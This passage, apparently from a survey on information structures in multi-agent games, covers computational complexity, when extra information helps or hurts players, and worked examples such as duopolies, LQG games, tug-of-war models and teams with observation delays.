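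The problem is harder when agents compete. In 2007 Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one of two opposing teams has a strategy with a positive expected payoff. They proved that this question is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, the class obtained by also giving the computer instant answers to problems in NP. Deciding this requires guessing a strategy of exponential size and then checking it against every reply by the other team.

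These are worst cases, and Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-agent RL with (Quasi-)Efficiency*, look for conditions that exclude them. They combine the common-information approach, including its assumption that beliefs do not depend on strategies, with a condition called observability. It requires that two different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different predictions about what the agents will jointly observe:

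$$\|\mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1.$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the two beliefs, $\mathbb{O}$ is the matrix of observation probabilities, and $\gamma$ is a positive number. Under this condition new observations gradually correct any error in an old belief, so the agents can keep only the most recent part of the shared record and still have nearly the right common belief. The number of steps they must keep, $L$, grows only logarithmically with the game's length and the required accuracy.

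The number of cases to solve is then roughly the number of possible combinations of observation and action per step, raised to the power $L$. Because $L$ is logarithmic, the running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If agents share information $d$ steps late, each also has up to $d$ steps of private information, and the exponent becomes roughly $L + d$. With four combinations per step and $L = 10$, there are about a million cases, and a delay of five steps multiplies that by about a thousand. The running time remains quasi-polynomial if the delay grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the game's length, but not if it grows in proportion to that length.

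For zero-sum games and teams, Liu and Zhang's method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. For other games, where computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even with one step, it finds an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. They also give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for agents who have to learn the model by playing.

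## Does seeing more, or sooner, make agents better off?

Extra information cannot worsen the best expected outcome a lone agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore it and use any strategy it had before. Blackwell used this idea in 1953 to rank sensors. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) recount in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* that, in the finite case, one sensor is at least as good as another in every one-agent problem exactly when adding noise to the first sensor's readings could produce the second's.

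An agent in a game can still ignore what it sees, but the others may not expect it to. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is $12 - q - r$ when they produce $q$ and $r$. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If firm 2 sees $q$ first, its best reply is $r = 6 - q/2$. By backward induction, firm 1 then produces 6 and earns 18, and firm 2 produces 3 and earns 9. Firm 2 would like to convince firm 1 that it will produce 4 regardless of $q$. But once firm 1 has produced 6, producing 4 would cut firm 2's profit from 9 to 8, so firm 1 has no reason to believe it.

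The harm depends on firm 1 knowing that firm 2 can see. If firm 2 looked in secret, firm 1 would still produce 4 and firm 2 would still earn 16. Neyman (1991) argues in *The Positive Value of Information* that the usual examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are part of one larger game, an agent whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium. This result does not protect a firm whose rival knows about its new sensor, because the rival's information has changed too.

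Information can also make everyone worse off. In an example by Bassan and co-authors that Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell, two people guess whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they guess the same colour, each gets \$2. If they guess different colours, the one who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second person always guesses the opposite of the first, and each gets \$3 on average. If only the second person knows it, that person's average rises to \$4 and the first person's falls to \$1. When both know it, both name the true colour and get \$2 each, less than when neither knew.

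This cannot happen in two kinds of game. The first is a zero-sum game in which only one agent gets more information. That agent can still use its old equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it at least its old equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. Pęski found exactly which changes in information always help one side in finite games. When the sensors' errors are independent, these changes make that side's sensor more informative, the opponent's less informative, or both. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the result to continuous readings and actions. The second kind includes teams. *Positive value of information in games* considers games in which, with the better information, one list of payoffs is at least as good for every agent as any other feasible list. That list is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any agent more. The agents may still end up in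 a worse equilibrium, as with the linear rules in Witsenhausen's problem.

Most games lie between these two kinds. In them, information improves agents' estimates and lets them react to one another's moves. When agents see imperfectly, it also gives each a reason to influence what the others believe. Some of these effects can make agents better off while others make them worse off.

### Watching a noisy budget

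The budget game with market noise separates the first two effects. In that version agent 2 wants to match $x = u + w$, agent 1's planned budget plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If agent 2 sees $x$ in time, it replies with $x/2$ and agent 1 plans 0.8. If $x$ arrives too late, agent 2 plays 0.5 and agent 1 plans 1. Their expected costs are:

| Agent 2 sees $x$ | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
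| In time | $0.20 + \sigma^2/4$ | $0.32 + \sigma^2/2$ |
| Too late | $0.25$ | $0.5 + \sigma^2$ |

Agent 2 always prefers to see $x$ in time because it can then follow the noise, which saves it $\sigma^2/2$, and because agent 1 plans a smaller budget, which saves agent 2 another 0.18.

Being watched gives agent 1 influence over $v$, which lowers its cost by 0.05. But agent 2 also reacts to the noise, which makes $v$ vary and adds $\sigma^2/4$ to agent 1's cost. Agent 1 therefore prefers to be watched only if $\sigma^2$ is below 0.2.

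A blurred view can suit agent 1 better than either extreme. Let agent 2 see $x$ through a noisy sensor and, as before, let $g$ be how far it trusts the sensor, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for an exact one. Agent 1 plans $4/(4+g)$, and the costs are

$$J^1 = \frac{4+g^2}{(4+g)^2} + \frac{g\,\sigma^2}{4}, \qquad J^2 = \frac{8}{(4+g)^2} + \sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac g2\Big).$$

Agent 2's cost falls steadily as $g$ rises. Agent 1's cost is lowest at a value of $g$ between 0 and 1 whenever $\sigma^2$ is positive and below 0.5. With $\sigma^2 = 0.3$, agent 1's cost is 0.25 if agent 2 is blind, 0.275 if agent 2 sees exactly, and 0.244 at $g = 0.27$. When agent 2 sees exactly, agent 1's plan of 0.8 is already its best budget, given that the average reply is half the budget. If the sensor is blurred slightly, the loss of influence therefore adds almost nothing to agent 1's cost, while the reaction to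 noise falls in proportion to the blurring.

Başar and Zhu (2011), in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, introduce a "price of information" to compare a game's outcomes under different information structures, and compute it for a class of LQ games with a one-dimensional state. A single number for the whole group can hide a conflict like the one here, where, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, prompt sight lowers the two agents' total cost from 1.75 to 1.27 but raises agent 1's cost from 0.25 to 0.45.

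This kind of influence is also fragile. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that a first mover loses its advantage if its choice is observed with even slight noise. A small error in firm 2's view of $q$ would act like sensor noise in the budget game without market noise, and both firms would go back to producing 4. Firm 2 would therefore do better with a slightly faulty sensor than with a perfect one. In the budget game with market noise, agent 1 keeps its influence because agent 2 wants to match $x$ itself. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and one theory of equilibrium selection picks it.

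### Better estimates of something nobody controls

Basar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, study games between two agents who don't observe each other. Each agent gets one noisy reading of a random quantity that neither can affect, and then both act once, at the same time. "Better information" means a smaller error variance in an agent's reading, and both agents know both variances.

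Their first game is an LQG model with costs

$$J^1 = c_1(x + u^1 + u^2)^2 + d_1(u^1)^2, \qquad J^2 = c_2(x + u^1 + u^2)^2 + d_2(u^2)^2,$$

where all the weights are positive. The two drivers who each had a single reading played this game with all weights equal to 1. The second game is a duopoly. The price is $\alpha - \beta(q + r)$, where demand $\alpha$ is uncertain, and each firm's profit is its revenue minus a multiple of its squared output.

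Basar and Ho prove that each game has exactly one equilibrium, with rules that are linear plus a constant. In the LQG model, better information for either agent lowers both agents' costs. In the duopoly, better information for one firm raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. Both results hold for all parameter values.

The contrast is striking because the strategies can be the same in both games. Set $\beta = 1$, ignore production costs, and give $x$ and $\alpha$ a variance of 1. Driver $i$ steers by $-a_i$ times its reading, and firm $i$ raises its output by $a_i$ for each unit by which its reading of demand exceeds the average. In both games the equilibrium conditions are

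$$a_1 = \frac{\rho_1(1 - a_2)}{2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{\rho_2(1 - a_1)}{2},$$

where $\rho_i$ is 1 for an exact sensor and 1/2 for one whose error variance is 1. The last column below shows what each firm earns beyond its profit when neither has a reading.

| Sensors | $a_1,\ a_2$ | Drivers 1 and 2 pay | Firms 1 and 2 earn in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both noisy | 1/5, 1/5 | 0.520, 0.520 | 0.080, 0.080 |
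| Agent 1's exact, agent 2's noisy | 3/7, 1/7 | 0.388, 0.245 | 0.184, 0.041 |
| Both exact | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.222, 0.222 | 0.111, 0.111 |

An agent with a better sensor responds more strongly, which leaves less variation for the other agent to respond to. This helps the other agent if it is a driver, because less of the offset remains, but hurts it if it is a firm. A firm profits from producing more when demand is high, and a well-informed rival has already brought the price down.

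When driver 1's sensor becomes exact, driver 2's cost falls by more than driver 1's. Basar and Ho found that this holds in general for a small sensor improvement in the LQG game with identical agents. If the agents have the same weights but different sensors, the one with the better sensor also has the higher cost. They call this the "odd couple" effect, after Neil Simon's comedy. The better-informed driver gains from its sensor, but it also does most of the steering, and the other driver benefits without the effort.

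Basar and Ho call the LQG model "team dominated", because a change in information moves both costs in the same direction, and the duopoly "zero sum dominated", because it moves them in opposite directions. These labels describe the results more than they explain them. Basar and Ho acknowledge that the two models are too specific to support conclusions about games in general. Their result also does not cover agents whose actions change what others observe. Li and colleagues consider a dynamic game with one better-informed agent, but their conclusion that richer information is beneficial depends on the formulas questioned earlier.

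In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) give another case in which the better-informed agent does worse than its partner. Two agents decide whether to invest. If both do, each gets $\theta$. An agent who invests alone gets $\theta - 1$, and one who doesn't invest gets nothing. $\theta$ is −1, 0.75 or 2, with equal probability. Agent 1 knows $\theta$, while agent 2 gets only a signal, which is "bad" when $\theta$ is −1, "good" when it is 2, and equally likely to be either when it is 0.75.

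In the only equilibrium, agent 1 invests unless $\theta = -1$, and agent 2 invests after a good signal. Their payoffs differ only when $\theta = 0.75$. In that state, agent 1 knows $\theta$ but can't predict whether agent 2 will invest, so it sometimes invests alone and averages 0.25. Agent 2 never invests alone and averages 0.375. Awaya and Krishna prove a version of the result for a continuous range of $\theta$. They stress that it compares two agents in one game, so it doesn't imply that agent 1 would gain by knowing less.

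### Pushing against someone who can see

In the tug-of-war that Babichenko solves with the noise-state method, the agents' actions do change what others observe. He also computes what happens if the two agents have to pool their private readings. With the same parameters as before, each agent then has a combined precision of 13, instead of 3 for one and 10 for the other. Pooling lowers both agents' costs, and by far more when their targets are opposed than when they share a target.

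Babichenko concludes that the gains are mostly strategic and owe little to better estimates of the state. The model's structure supports the first claim. An agent's target affects only its average action and doesn't appear in the equations for its response to random shocks. Agents therefore respond to shocks in the same way, and make the same estimation errors, whether their targets are opposed or common. The difference between the two cases must come from how hard the agents push on average.

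A game with two steps shows how sight can change that. Both agents push a state that starts at 0, a gust $w$ of variance $\sigma^2$ hits it, and they push again:

$$x_2 = u_1^1 + u_1^2 + w, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + u_2^1 + u_2^2.$$

Each agent's loss is the squared distance of $x_3$ from its target plus the squares of its own two pushes. Either both agents see $x_2$ exactly before the second push, or neither sees it.

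| Targets | Neither sees $x_2$: each pays | Both see $x_2$: each pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | $3 + \sigma^2$ | $2.44 + 0.22\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1 and 1 | $0.12 + \sigma^2$ | $0.13 + 0.22\,\sigma^2$ |

Better estimates save each agent $0.78\,\sigma^2$ whatever the targets are. The remaining difference arises because each agent expects the other to react to what it sees. If agent 1 pushes the state one unit further at the first step and agent 2 can see it, agent 2's second push moves a third of a unit in the opposite direction. With opposed targets, this reaction leads both agents to reduce their first pushes from 1 to 2/3, which saves effort because the two pushes cancel anyway. With a common target, the same reaction leads each agent to leave more of the useful work to the other, and without a gust both are slightly worse off because they can see.

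Babichenko attributes the strategic gain from pooling to agents no longer being able to manipulate one another's beliefs. The two-step game suggests that a simpler force may also contribute. When agents pool their readings, each sees more clearly what the other has done and can offset it, so pushing hard gains less. No agent in the two-step game holds a false belief in equilibrium, yet the targets matter in the same way.

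In a second experiment, the agents have different effort weights, 0.05 and 0.2, and a total sensor precision of 20 to divide between them. Giving all of it to the agent with the lower effort weight lowers both agents' costs. Babichenko calls this "information starvation" because the other agent is better off with no sensor than with one whose precision is taken from its opponent.

The two-step game reproduces part of this. Keep the opposed targets, and multiply agent 1's squared pushes by 0.05 and agent 2's by 0.2. Without the contribution of the gust, which is at most $0.17\,\sigma^2$ for either agent, the results are:

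| Who sees $x_2$ | First pushes of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 | 4.96, −0.42 | 2.53 | 18.4 |
| Only agent 2 | 2.04, −6.94 | 8.06 | 21.2 |
| Both | 4.96, −1.95 | 3.21 | 18.0 |

If there is only one sensor, both agents want agent 1 to have it. Agent 1 is penalized so little for pushing that, when it alone can see, it undoes about 95% of agent 2's first push. Agent 2 knows this and hardly pushes. When only agent 2 can see, it undoes five sixths of agent 1's first push, and agent 1 makes up for this with a last push of 12.2.

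Giving agent 2 a sensor while agent 1 keeps its own lowers agent 2's cost a little, but it raises agent 1's cost by more and increases their total effort. So agent 2 accepts having no sensor here only because the alternative is that agent 1 has none. Whether information helps depends more on whose pushes it discourages than on how accurate the estimates become.

### Partners who hear late

The common-target row of the two-step game suggests that partners may work harder when they cannot see each other's progress. Gordon, Marlats and Menager (2021) study this in *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*. Their model is a joint project that needs one success, by any member, and yields nothing until then. Effort is costly. Each agent learns of its own success at once but of a partner's only after a delay.

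In equilibrium the agents alternate between working as hard as they can and not working at all. They stop because news of success is delayed, so a partner may already have finished, which would make further effort wasted. If a partner at full effort has a 10% chance of success each day, then after six days of work whose outcome is still unknown, there is a 47% chance that the partner has already finished. During a break nobody can succeed, so the uncertainty stops growing. Once the agents learn that the earlier work did not succeed, effort is worthwhile again.

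Faster transmission makes the breaks shorter and more frequent, but it doesn't necessarily make agents work more. Gordon and colleagues find that when a small delay is introduced where there was none, patient agents make more effort on average and finish the project sooner on average. The likely reason is that prompt news gives agents more reason to wait and see whether a partner succeeds. Members of larger teams also make less effort on average but are better off, according to the summary of a seminar by Ménager on the project.

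Agents who finish sooner may not be better off, because they also put in more effort. *Observation delays and cycles*, an earlier summary by Menager, Gordon and Marlats (2017), reports that in the symmetric equilibrium the payoff with a delay cycles regularly above and below the payoff without one. Better transmission can therefore raise or lower welfare in these teams. It reduces the effort wasted on a finished project, but it also makes it easier for each partner to leave the work to the others.
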